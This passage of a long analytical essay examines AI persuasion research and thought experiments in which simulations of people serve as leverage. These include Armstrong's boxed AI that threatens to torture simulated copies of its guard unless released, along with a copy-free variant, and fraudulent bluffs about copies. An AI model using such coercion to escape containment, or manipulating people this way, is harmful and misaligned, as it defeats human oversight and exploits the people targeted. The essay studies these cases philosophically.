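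Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported what looked like a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without the facts. If the odds were even to begin with, this would raise the chance from 50 to 64 per cent. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, the odds were only 22 per cent higher than with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

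A controller would want to compare GPT-4's results with and without the facts. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 per cent to a rise of 128 per cent, so they may have helped a lot or not at all.

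Other results also conflict. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024) found, across studies with 1,788 people in total, that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (*Reply to Teeny and Matz*, 2024) also report no gain from tailoring political messages to people's demographics, but they warn that better models or methods might show one.

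The kind of information used may explain part of this. Personality may be better at predicting which advertisement someone will like than age is at predicting which argument about taxes will persuade them. The length of the messages may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to select a few arguments, while the models in the 2025 political experiments could include many more. A profile also doesn't help a persuader choose an argument if everyone responds best to the same one.

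Using a wrong profile can be worse than using none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. This fits the earlier calculation that a controller who guesses people's types badly enough should ignore his guesses. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only the second of the paper's two studies. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating program that used personal information moved people 0.48 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.78 for a simple program, although the margins of error were wide. A program that combined personal information with made-up statistics did better than either.

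In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a description based on a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes, in which a score of four out of five might become "often stays on task". For a third, it had only that day's conversation. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study was about advice, so it doesn't show whether summaries of five days of conversation would help someone sell the participants anything.

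### Using every argument

The most persuasive systems in these experiments seem to rely on quantity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

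Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to provide information. They mention no profile of the people it talked to, so it seems to have known only what each person typed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with eight hours of coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims was a worse predictor, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

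Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, on the other person's values or on careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts. This is surprising if persuasion depends on understanding the individual, though the persuaders may have been bad at using what they learned.

The experiments don't show why the number of claims matters. One possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues suggest is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, quantity can replace knowledge of the target. In the earlier example with three messages, perfect simulation got a yes 79 per cent of the time by finding a message that worked whenever there was one. A controller who put all three messages into one conversation would do just as well without a model, if the messages did not weaken each other. The fundraiser has less scope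 to do this in a letter, since the woman may stop reading after the first page.

One technique from the 2025 political experiments is closer to what the fundraiser does with his emulation. At each turn, the program wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how far each reply would move the person's opinion, and the program sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points to the effect of the open-source models and an average of 0.63 points to the effect of models such as GPT-4o. Instead of testing letters on a copy of the woman, the fundraiser could test them on a scorer like this, which only has to produce a number.

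### When saying everything fails

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that a persuader loses by saying everything. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Moore and colleagues were interested in how it is used to plan, for example by working out what someone doesn't know and then telling them the one fact that will change their mind.

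The persuader in the game wants a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The target doesn't know four of these facts. Two of the four would win the target over to the persuader's proposal, but all four together would make the target choose a different one. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

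(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both helpful ones then come up. Revealing more facts raises the second chance but lowers the first. A random persuader's best chance of success is about 7.5 per cent, from revealing six facts.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best suited its values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the second, human targets played the same role with values the researchers assigned. In the third, human targets used their own values. The persuaders were people or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In half the conditions, the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half they had to find out. The table shows how often the persuaders succeeded.

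| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | People, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was no better than chance unless it could see the bot's values and knowledge. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. With human targets, it took much the same approach and succeeded about half the time, even though it averaged less than one question every two games when the target's mind was hidden in the second experiment. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the bot only 2 per cent of the time.

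People were easier to persuade partly because they cooperated. They volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals suited them equally well, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. In the second experiment, people's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19 per cent of games, so they were not simply making mistakes. In the third experiment, o3 may also have changed what people cared about.

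Moore and colleagues conclude that a language model can persuade people without a causal model of how their beliefs and desires produce their choices. They add that o3 might have failed against the bot for other reasons, such as poor planning over several steps. Newer models may do better. The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, and whether o3 gained significantly from seeing real people's values depends on which games the analysis excludes.

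The first experiment is the clearest case here in which knowing about the target made a large difference, but the persuader needed to know very little. The bot could like, dislike or be indifferent to each of three things, which gives 27 possible sets of values. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine facts it lacked. That makes at most 3,402 combinations, few enough to label with 12 bits. But the researchers built the bot so that these details determined its choice. A guarded human might be just as hard to persuade and have a far more complex mind.

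### Predicting a group and predicting one person

The fundraiser could also give a language model the transcript of a long interview with the woman and have it answer letters as she would. Developers often call this a digital twin, though it is based on her words rather than a scan of her brain.

Twins can be right about a group but wrong about many of its members. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 women will donate, and 300 of their twins, effectively chosen at random, say yes. The total is exactly right, but on average the twins' answers are correct for only 58 per cent of the women. Predicting that nobody will donate would be correct for 70 per cent. Accuracy about the group is enough if the fundraiser wants one letter for the whole mailing list. To choose a letter for one woman, he needs to know how her response to each letter differs from other people's.

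No twin should be expected to match someone perfectly, because people don't always match themselves. Suppose the woman would say yes to a certain question on nine days out of ten, independently each day. Her answers on two different days agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A twin that copied her previous answer would be right 82 per cent of the time, and one that always predicted yes, her usual answer, would be right 90 per cent of the time. Doing better would require information about what was different on the tenth day. An emulation from a scan made that morning might contain that, but an interview from last month would not.

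Researchers can allow for a person's inconsistency by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If the person was consistent 82 per cent of the time and the twin was right 70 per cent of the time, the twin would score 70/82, or about 85 per cent. This is a fair way to judge the twin, but the score can be misleading if most people give the same answer, because a program that knew nothing about the person might score as well by giving the most common answer to every question.

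The games that Moore and colleagues excluded show how badly a simple model of an individual can predict choices. In the third experiment, they used a survey of each target's values to work out which of the three proposals the target should prefer before any persuasion. The target chose that proposal in only 146 of 370 completed games, or 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Bad modelling may not be the only cause. In the second experiment, targets were told what to value and could earn money by choosing well, yet they made the expected first choice only half the time, probably because some of them were confused or careless.

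Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models could predict how much a conversation would change a person's belief. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend more money or rely on it emotionally. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The best models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions could account for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. The models also tended to underestimate how much people's beliefs changed.

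Language models can influence people whose individual reactions they predict rather poorly, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug that helps most patients without knowing which ones it will help.

### Reluctant people and costly acts

Most of these experiments measured people's stated opinions a few minutes after a conversation, and much of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

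Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, report experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They also compared AI with professional canvassers, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what donations achieve. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

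Signing a petition or donating a few pence takes very little effort or money. People may also be easy to influence when they have no settled view. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced a fictional situation they knew nothing about, and an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations. The results suggest that people tend to side with the assistant even when it doesn't tailor its arguments to them.

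Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard arguments for, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. But these participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so the experiments did not include people who would have thrown the fundraiser's letter away unread.

A political campaign can succeed while failing to persuade half its audience, but a controller who wants one particular woman to leave her husband or hand over her savings has one target and perhaps only one chance. A long list of arguments may just make her suspicious. Detailed knowledge of an individual would plausibly help most in cases like this, which these experiments barely test.

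Even in ordinary fundraising, a controller might use more detail than he needs. If every charity can use an AI that recites dozens of facts, none gains an advantage by using one. The small gain from knowing each donor better might then decide who gets the money, and a charity that could run emulations cheaply would have a reason to try them.

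## When the simulation itself is the means of influence

So far the fundraiser has used his simulation only to choose a letter, and the woman has never heard of it. He could instead write to her about the simulation to put pressure on her. He might threaten to hurt it and count on her caring what happens to it. He might make the same threat and add that she could be the simulation herself. Or he might tell her that the simulation has already made the choice she now faces, and that a large reward depends on what it chose.

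A model that isn't a person may be enough to predict what someone will do. It is less clear that such a model would be enough when the simulation itself is the means of influence, because these methods seem to depend on the simulation being a person.

### A copy as a hostage

If the copy is a hostage, the threat can work even when the woman has no doubt about who she is, as long as she minds the copy's suffering, as she might mind a stranger's or a dog's. So the copy doesn't have to be a person. A simulation with her capacity for pain but without her memories or plans would be enough, provided she believed it could feel pain.

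A kidnapper can send a human hostage home, but the woman can't check that the fundraiser has deleted every copy of a digital one. If she pays this month, he can run a copy again next month and ask for more. A careful target might refuse for this reason alone.

The threat also fails against anyone who doesn't care about copies. Writers on AI have worried that this gives ruthless agents an advantage. A machine that cares about suffering has a reason to give in when someone threatens to torture simulated people, while a machine that only wants to make paperclips doesn't. A controller who wants to pressure a selfish target has to make the target fear for themselves.

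### Dr. Evil and the AI in a box

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga imagines a threat of this kind. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate, Dup, has experiences indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's and is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

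Elga thinks Dr. Evil is no longer entitled to be certain that he is the original, so he can't ignore the threat just because he doesn't care about duplicates. He knows that two people are having exactly this experience and that both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, though only one of them did. He can't work out from his memories which one he is. Elga concludes that he should be equally confident of being Dr. Evil and of being Dup, and that he ought to surrender if he would rather give up his plans than risk torture.

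In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, described a similar threat made by a computer. A man called Dave guards an AI that can only compute and exchange text with him. The AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand years of subjective time. It adds that it will put every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and torture only those that refuse to let it out, then asks how sure he is that he isn't one of the copies.

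If Dave believes all this and applies Elga's principle to a million copies, his credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he is the original should be about one in a million. If he is a copy, he can't let anything out, and agreeing would only save him from torture. The real Dave isn't in danger of this torture, and he gives in only because he can't tell that he is the real one.

An AI probably couldn't reconstruct Dave's brain from a few lines of text, but a variant of the threat works without copies of him. The AI says that if the person outside refuses, it will create millions of conscious beings of various kinds, put them through the same conversation, and torture them whatever they answer. If Dave refuses, he can work out that the person outside has refused, since he is either that person or one of the beings created because of the refusal. He is then almost certainly about to be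 tortured. If he agrees, he might still be the person outside, and the other beings might never exist.

An evidential decision theorist therefore has a reason to agree, but a causal decision theorist doesn't have this reason, because Dave's answer can't change which being he is. The AI could carry out the threat knowing almost nothing about Dave, but it would need to create conscious beings who could wonder who they were. Prediction risked creating a person because accuracy might require a detailed simulation, whereas here a controller might create millions of people without an accurate model of the target.

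### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga defends a general principle, which he calls Indifference. It says that you should give equal credence to being any of the individuals in the world, at any time, whose state is subjectively indistinguishable from yours. He argues for it using a man called Al. Researchers put Al to sleep and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they then make a duplicate of him, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The argument goes as follows:

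1. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 0.1, because he has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should stay at 0.1, because the duplication happens in the same way whatever the result.
3. If he instead learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 0.1.
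4. Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if, given tails, he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Each of these possibilities therefore has a credence of 0.45.
5. By claim 2, "heads and Al" must be a ninth as likely as "tails and Al", which makes it 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for "heads and the duplicate".
6. So his credence that he is Al is 0.45 + 0.05, or one half.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Al knew beforehand that heads had a 10 per cent chance, and Elga says that waking up gives Al no new information about the coin.

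A critic can reply that this is circular. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is the original, leaving aside the fact that he has woken up. If the coin landed heads, he wakes only if he is the original, which has probability *a*. If it landed tails, he wakes only if he is the duplicate, which has probability 1 − *a*. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads after waking should be

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)].

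This equals 0.1 only if *a* is one half, which is what Elga wanted to prove.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's normally involve confusing risk with uncertainty. Risk usually means that the odds are known, as with a fair coin, and uncertainty that there is no basis for assigning any. Weatherson also argues that such principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. These are serious objections to the figure of one half, but a controller doesn't need that figure, because Dr. Evil may surrender even if he only thinks there is some real chance that he is Dup.

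Elga's principle also applies only to individuals in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to say that you should be as confident of being a brain in a vat as of being an ordinary person merely because the brain would have the same experiences. So Dave can use the principle to divide his credence once he accepts that the copies exist and have experiences like his, but not to decide how far to believe the AI.

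### The simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem

A controller can also use a simulation to offer a reward. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it expects you to take that box and leave another $1,000 behind. The predictor might make its forecast by simulating you. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an even number of letters, so Aaronson calls predicting it "you-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor would have to simulate you, and so must hold another copy of you.

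As you stand in front of the boxes, you might then be that copy. If so, your choice determines, by ordinary causation, whether the predictor puts in the million. Aaronson says this is the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him. Neal (2006) gives the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, having first written it up twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He finds it strange that earlier writers missed it. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him, but he didn't consider that he might be the replica.

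The table shows what the real chooser receives in each case.

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real chooser takes one box | You are the simulation, and the real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
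| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Let *p* be your credence that you are the simulation. On causal decision theory, taking one box is better if

1,000,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is greater than 1/1001. Neal sets *p* at one half, so the expected gain from taking one box is $499,500. Causal decision theorists, who normally recommend taking both boxes, should therefore take one if they know that the predictor uses a conscious simulation. For evidential decision theorists the gain is nearly twice as large when the simulation is accurate, because your choice is also evidence that the other chooser will do the same.

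This assumes that the simulation wants the real chooser to have the money. The simulation will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, so it can't spend anything itself. If you wouldn't care about the real chooser if you were the simulation, you should decide as though you were real, which brings back the usual dispute over whether to take one box or two. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real chooser's. He even doubts that it is coherent, because who "I" am changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to plan for the future.

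Dr. Evil can coherently care about the man who will wake up in his bed tomorrow and not about his duplicate, Dup, because he expects to become the man in the bed. But a controller can avoid this problem by offering a prize that benefits someone else. As Neal noted in 2006, you might have intended all along to give the money to a good cause. The woman and a simulation of her would presumably both want a children's hospital to get £1 million, whichever of them was real.

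An honest fundraiser would lose a great deal by making this offer, since he would pay £1 million to get £1,000. If she has to give up *K* for the chance of a prize worth *M*, she should accept when *p* is greater than *K*/(*K* + *M*). If he pays the prize out of his own pocket, he profits only when *M* is smaller than *K*, and she should then accept only if *p* is above one half. If there is only one simulation, she has no reason to be that confident of being it. He would need a prize worth more to her than it cost him, or he would have to lie.

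If the simulations are imperfect, the predictor might run three and go by the majority. Neal shows that it is then best to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998 and otherwise take both. This raises the expected winnings only eight cents above $1 million, but it shows that the chooser and the simulations don't all have to make the same choice. Any one of them can take both boxes, and most of the simulations will still take one.

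### An argument that the simulation must be conscious

Suppose the fundraiser wants to use these methods without creating a person. The woman seems to have a simple reply:

1. I know that I am conscious.
2. A simulation that is not a person is not conscious.
3. So I am not a simulation of that kind.
4. The threat to torture me as a copy, and the offer that depends on a simulation's choice, can influence me only if I might be the simulation.
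5. So the fundraiser can't influence me in these ways with a simulation that is not a person.

If this argument is sound, controllers who want to use self-location or a simulated choice have to create people. The argument doesn't apply to the hostage threat, because the woman can care about a copy without suspecting that she is one.

The second claim is false as it stands, since a simulation might feel fear without being a person. But the woman knows more than that she is conscious. She knows that she is reading a letter, remembering her childhood and worrying about what will happen to her. She can therefore rule out being a simulation that has no such thoughts, even one that can feel pain.

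The simulations she can't rule out have experiences indistinguishable from hers. Such a simulation could think about itself and expect a future, and on most views it would be a person. A possible exception is a simulation that has only the thoughts she is having at this moment, with no other memories behind them. Philosophers could disagree about whether that was a person, but it is hard to see how it could think about the letter for ten minutes as she would. The argument therefore works better if its second claim is about experiences like hers rather than consciousness in general.

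Elga's principle fits this version of the argument, because it covers only individuals whose states are *subjectively* indistinguishable, and an unconscious program has no subjective state. Dr. Evil can't use the same defence, because Elga stipulates that Dup has experiences.

Neal also thinks consciousness makes a difference. In a footnote to his later paper, he considers someone who believes that a detailed simulation would be a zombie. This person knows they aren't a zombie, so they know they aren't the simulation. Neal thinks they should treat the prediction as if the predictor had made it by sorting people into categories, though he doesn't argue for this.

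He thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. In one example he discusses, a gene inclines people towards one choice or the other, and the predictor reads your genes. After the boxes are filled, someone offers to tell you for $500 which version of the gene you have. You would take both boxes whatever the answer, so the information is worth nothing and you might as well take both now. The philosopher Arif Ahmed disagrees, saying that people who know the result face a different problem because their choice is no longer a sign of what is in the box.

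On Neal's view, then, you should take one box if the predictor's simulation of you is conscious and both if it isn't, even if the simulations are equally detailed and the predictions equally accurate. This is surprising, because whether the simulation is conscious makes no difference to the prediction.

### When a bluff is enough

The argument would at most show that the woman can ignore a simulation if she *knows* that it has no experiences like hers, not that a conscious simulation has to exist. If the fundraiser lies about having copies and she believes him, she has the same reason to be afraid as if he were telling the truth. Elga rules out bluffing by stipulating that the Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone, but a real controller wouldn't be so honest.

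People respond to predictions that nobody has made. Shafir and Tversky's experiment needed only a plausible story that a program, which didn't exist, had predicted people's choices. The participants didn't have to believe that they might be simulated, which is harder to accept. Few people today would believe a letter from a charity claiming that they might be inside its computer.

Better technology would make the bluff more convincing. If companies openly ran emulations of their customers, the woman would have to take the letter seriously even if this fundraiser had none. A controller who never creates a simulated person could therefore benefit from others doing so.

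The fundraiser also has to avoid testing the letter on an emulation. If emulations are conscious, the test would create a simulated person who reads the letter, which would make his bluff partly true. He would then have created a person just to check whether the letter works without one.

### When doubt is enough

If the woman believes that the simulations exist but is unsure whether they are conscious, she can't conclude that she isn't one of them. Suppose the fundraiser convincingly claims to be running 1,000 copies of her, all reading the same letter, and her credence that such copies are conscious is only 0.01. If they are conscious, 1,001 beings are having her experience, and otherwise only she is.

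How likely it is that she is a copy depends on whether the number of observers is itself evidence. The *self-sampling* rule tells her to reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers. If the class contains only those who are having her present experience, the rule gives her no reason to change her credence that the copies are conscious. Her credence that she is a copy is then

0.01 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 0.01.

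The *self-indication* rule says that her existence is evidence for there being more observers. She should therefore weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies:

Copies conscious: 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01

Copies not conscious: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The weights add up to 11. The 1,000 copies account for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 of this, so her credence that she is a copy is 10/11, or about 0.91.

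Combining self-sampling with self-indication gives the same answer whatever class of observers she uses, provided the class includes everyone who might be having her experience. With self-sampling alone, the answer depends on the class. Suppose she counts herself as a random member of a class that also contains eight billion other people. Her experience is then about a thousand times more common in that class if the copies are conscious, so self-sampling also gives about 0.91. In his 2006 paper, Neal objects that no fact about the world determines which class to use, so it is unreasonable for the choice to affect what we believe.

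Aaronson adapts a puzzle from Bostrom to show why neither answer is comfortable. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious. If it lands heads, she wakes a thousand copies of you in identical white rooms. If it lands tails, she wakes only you, also in a white room. On waking, you might insist that the chance of heads is still one half. But if she paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue after heads, and you wake in a white room, then by Bayes' theorem tails is about a thousand times more likely than heads, since almost all the copies would have seen blue. Many people find this as hard to accept as odds of 1,000 to 1 for heads in the original puzzle, yet they can't consistently answer one half in both versions.

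The self-indication rule would give a dishonest fundraiser a great deal of power. If *c* is the woman's credence that the copies are conscious and *N* is their number, the rule makes her credence that she is a copy

*cN*/(1 + *cN*).

With a million copies instead of a thousand, this rises from 0.91 to 0.9999. He can just as easily write a larger number in his letter. The woman can resist by giving less credence to larger claims. If she thinks a claim of a million copies is a thousand times less likely to be true than a claim of a thousand, he gains nothing by exaggerating.

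Bostrom rejects the self-indication rule because of a similar problem. A "presumptuous philosopher" who follows it would be almost certain that the universe contains trillions of intelligent species rather than ten, and would dismiss nearly any experimental evidence against this. Neal thinks this case is inconclusive when the two theories disagree about the size of the universe. He proposes that people instead condition on the fact that *someone* with exactly their memories exists. This usually gives the same answer as combining self-sampling with self-indication. But if the copies' experiences matched the woman's perfectly, someone with her memories would exist whether or not the copies were conscious, so Neal's rule seems to leave her credence near 0.01. If each copy's experience differed slightly at random, more conscious copies would make it more likely that someone had exactly her experience,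 and her credence would again be about 0.91.

Nobody has settled which of these rules is right. But many people would write a small cheque to avoid a 1 per cent chance of torture, so the threat could work even if the lower figure is correct.

A much smaller *c* is enough in Newcomb's problem. The choice between the rules hardly matters there, because there is only one simulation. With self-sampling among those who share your experience, your credence that you are the simulation is *c*/2, which exceeds 1/1001 if *c* is above about 0.002. With self-indication it is *c*/(1 + *c*), which exceeds 1/1001 if *c* is above 0.001. So if you think there is even a 1 per cent chance that the simulation is conscious, and you want the real chooser to have the money, you should take one box. You would have to be extremely confident that computers can't be conscious to follow Neal's advice about zombies.

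### A simulation that makes the same decision

Suppose the woman *is* that confident, and is also right. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has run an unconscious program that goes through all her reasoning. She tells herself that she is conscious, concludes that she isn't the simulation, and takes both boxes. But the program also produced the sentence "I know that I am conscious", reached the same conclusion and took both boxes, so the predictor left the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. If she were disposed to ignore the argument and take only the opaque box, the program would have done that too, and she would get $1 million.

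Her argument led her to a true belief about who she is, but it cost her $999,000. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares developed, explains the loss by treating a decision as the output of a function. Under this theory, you should choose the output that has the best results wherever that function is computed, including in any accurate simulation of you. The woman should take one box even if she is sure she isn't the program, because the program computes the same decision whether or not it is conscious.

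If functional decision theory is right, the fundraiser could base an offer on a program that decides as the woman would, tell her truthfully that the program isn't a person, and still give her a good reason to send the cheque. This is a serious objection to the claim that such a simulation can influence her only if she might be the simulation.

A causal decision theorist will still recommend taking both boxes. If the program is unconscious, she is certainly in front of the real boxes, and nothing she does now can change their contents. Both sides agree that people who take one box tend to leave richer, but they disagree about whether this shows that taking one box is rational or only that the predictor rewards irrational people.

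Functional decision theory also needs an account of when two systems compute the same decision. An emulation that follows her reasoning neuron by neuron presumably computes the same decision she does, but a predictor that relies on her birthplace presumably doesn't, since its forecast would be the same however she reasoned. Many cases fall in between, such as a trained network that usually reaches the same answers she does by some other method, and there is no agreed way to classify them.

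The theory doesn't make the threat of torture effective if the woman knows that the copies feel nothing. Nobody will suffer when the fundraiser "tortures" them, and the fact that they make the same decision as she does gives her no reason to pay. So a simulation that she knows isn't conscious might be enough for an offer, but a threat of this kind requires her to think that the copies might be conscious.

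### Refusing threats

Many people who discussed Armstrong's case said Dave should switch the AI off as soon as it makes the threat. If he reliably refuses threats, an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him would predict this and have no reason to threaten him, or perhaps even to create the copies.

This reply is natural on functional decision theory, because Dave's way of deciding affects what the AI does before it speaks to him. The theory supports taking one box, and it can also support refusing blackmail. Refusal is harder to justify on causal decision theory, because once Dave has received the threat and believes he is probably a copy, giving in may well have the best consequences from then on.

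However, his refusal has to be very reliable. Suppose a threat would cost the fundraiser £1 and could bring in £1,000. The threat is worth making if the chance that the woman will pay is greater than one in a thousand. Few people could be that sure of how they would respond to a credible threat of torture, and a controller could hardly be that sure of their response either.

The controller also has to find out that the target refuses. If a rough model of her character is enough to tell him, nobody needs to suffer. But he might run the emulation to see whether she would give in, and so create and threaten a person only to learn that she refuses. He might also move on to people who resemble her but are less stubborn.

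A blackmailer can try to commit himself first by making it known that he will threaten everyone and carry out every threat, whatever they have resolved. If he succeeds, the woman's policy of refusing no longer deters him. She can then resolve to ignore commitments like his, and he can resolve to ignore hers. If both keep their word, he gets no money and she gains nothing by refusing, but the copies still suffer. It isn't clear who should back down, or whether there is a general answer.

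It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. If an AI tortures simulated people because it enjoys it and then offers to stop for a price, paying may be a good bargain, since it would have tortured them anyway. If it started torturing them to get the money, paying rewards blackmail. The two cases look the same from outside, so an AI that expects people to pay only in the first case could pretend to enjoy torture.

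One proposed defence uses simulations against the blackmailer. Dave could commit to later creating far more copies of himself in the same situation than the boxed AI could run, and to giving every copy that refuses a happy life. If he applies Elga's principle to all of them, he is more likely to be one of the copies awaiting a reward than one awaiting torture. But to keep his promise, he would have to create millions of people and let each believe they might be about to suffer for a thousand years.

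## Whether a controller can be held to models that are not persons

Suppose a law let the fundraiser model the woman as closely as he liked, provided none of his models was a person. To obey it, he would have to know which programs are persons, and philosophers disagree about nearly all the cases that would interest him. Yudkowsky proposed a test that avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to settle every case.

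### The nonperson predicate

Yudkowsky defines a *nonperson predicate* as a function that takes a program and always returns 1 if the program is a person, but may return 1 or 0 if it isn't. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, while a result of 1 means "don't know".

A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but be useless. Arbital therefore adds that the test must also clear some complicated programs, including some that model humans acceptably well. For the fundraiser, the test must clear at least one model whose accuracy reaches *a*, the lowest accuracy of real use to him, so it isn't enough that such a model could exist without being a person.

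Yudkowsky imagines a toolbox of these tests. Quick, crude ones would clear most programs, and more specialised ones would deal with models of people. A controller could run any program that at least one test had cleared. The toolbox would be more useful than any single test, but the tests' mistakes would add up. If ten tests each wrongly cleared one in a thousand of the programs that are persons, and no two tests cleared the same ones, the toolbox would wrongly clear one in a hundred.

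Yudkowsky wrote that, in theory, half a solution to the problem of consciousness would be enough, since the test only has to identify programs that are *not* conscious. But he suspected that nobody can clear up only half of their confusion about it. Even half a solution requires solid knowledge of something that every conscious program must have. In 2008 he admitted that he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate, and Arbital's later entry still treats finding one as a research problem.

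It is also unclear what the test should certify. One commenter on Arbital complained that Yudkowsky moves between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which means only "intelligent". If the test excluded only moral persons, it might pass a program containing little more than the woman's circuits for fear. To prevent this, the test would have to certify that a program is not a moral patient at all, and fewer programs could pass.

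### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property of input-output behaviour. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program H that may or may not eventually stop.
2. Write a new program that runs H first and then, if H stops, behaves in a way that has the property.
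3. The new program has the property only if H stops.
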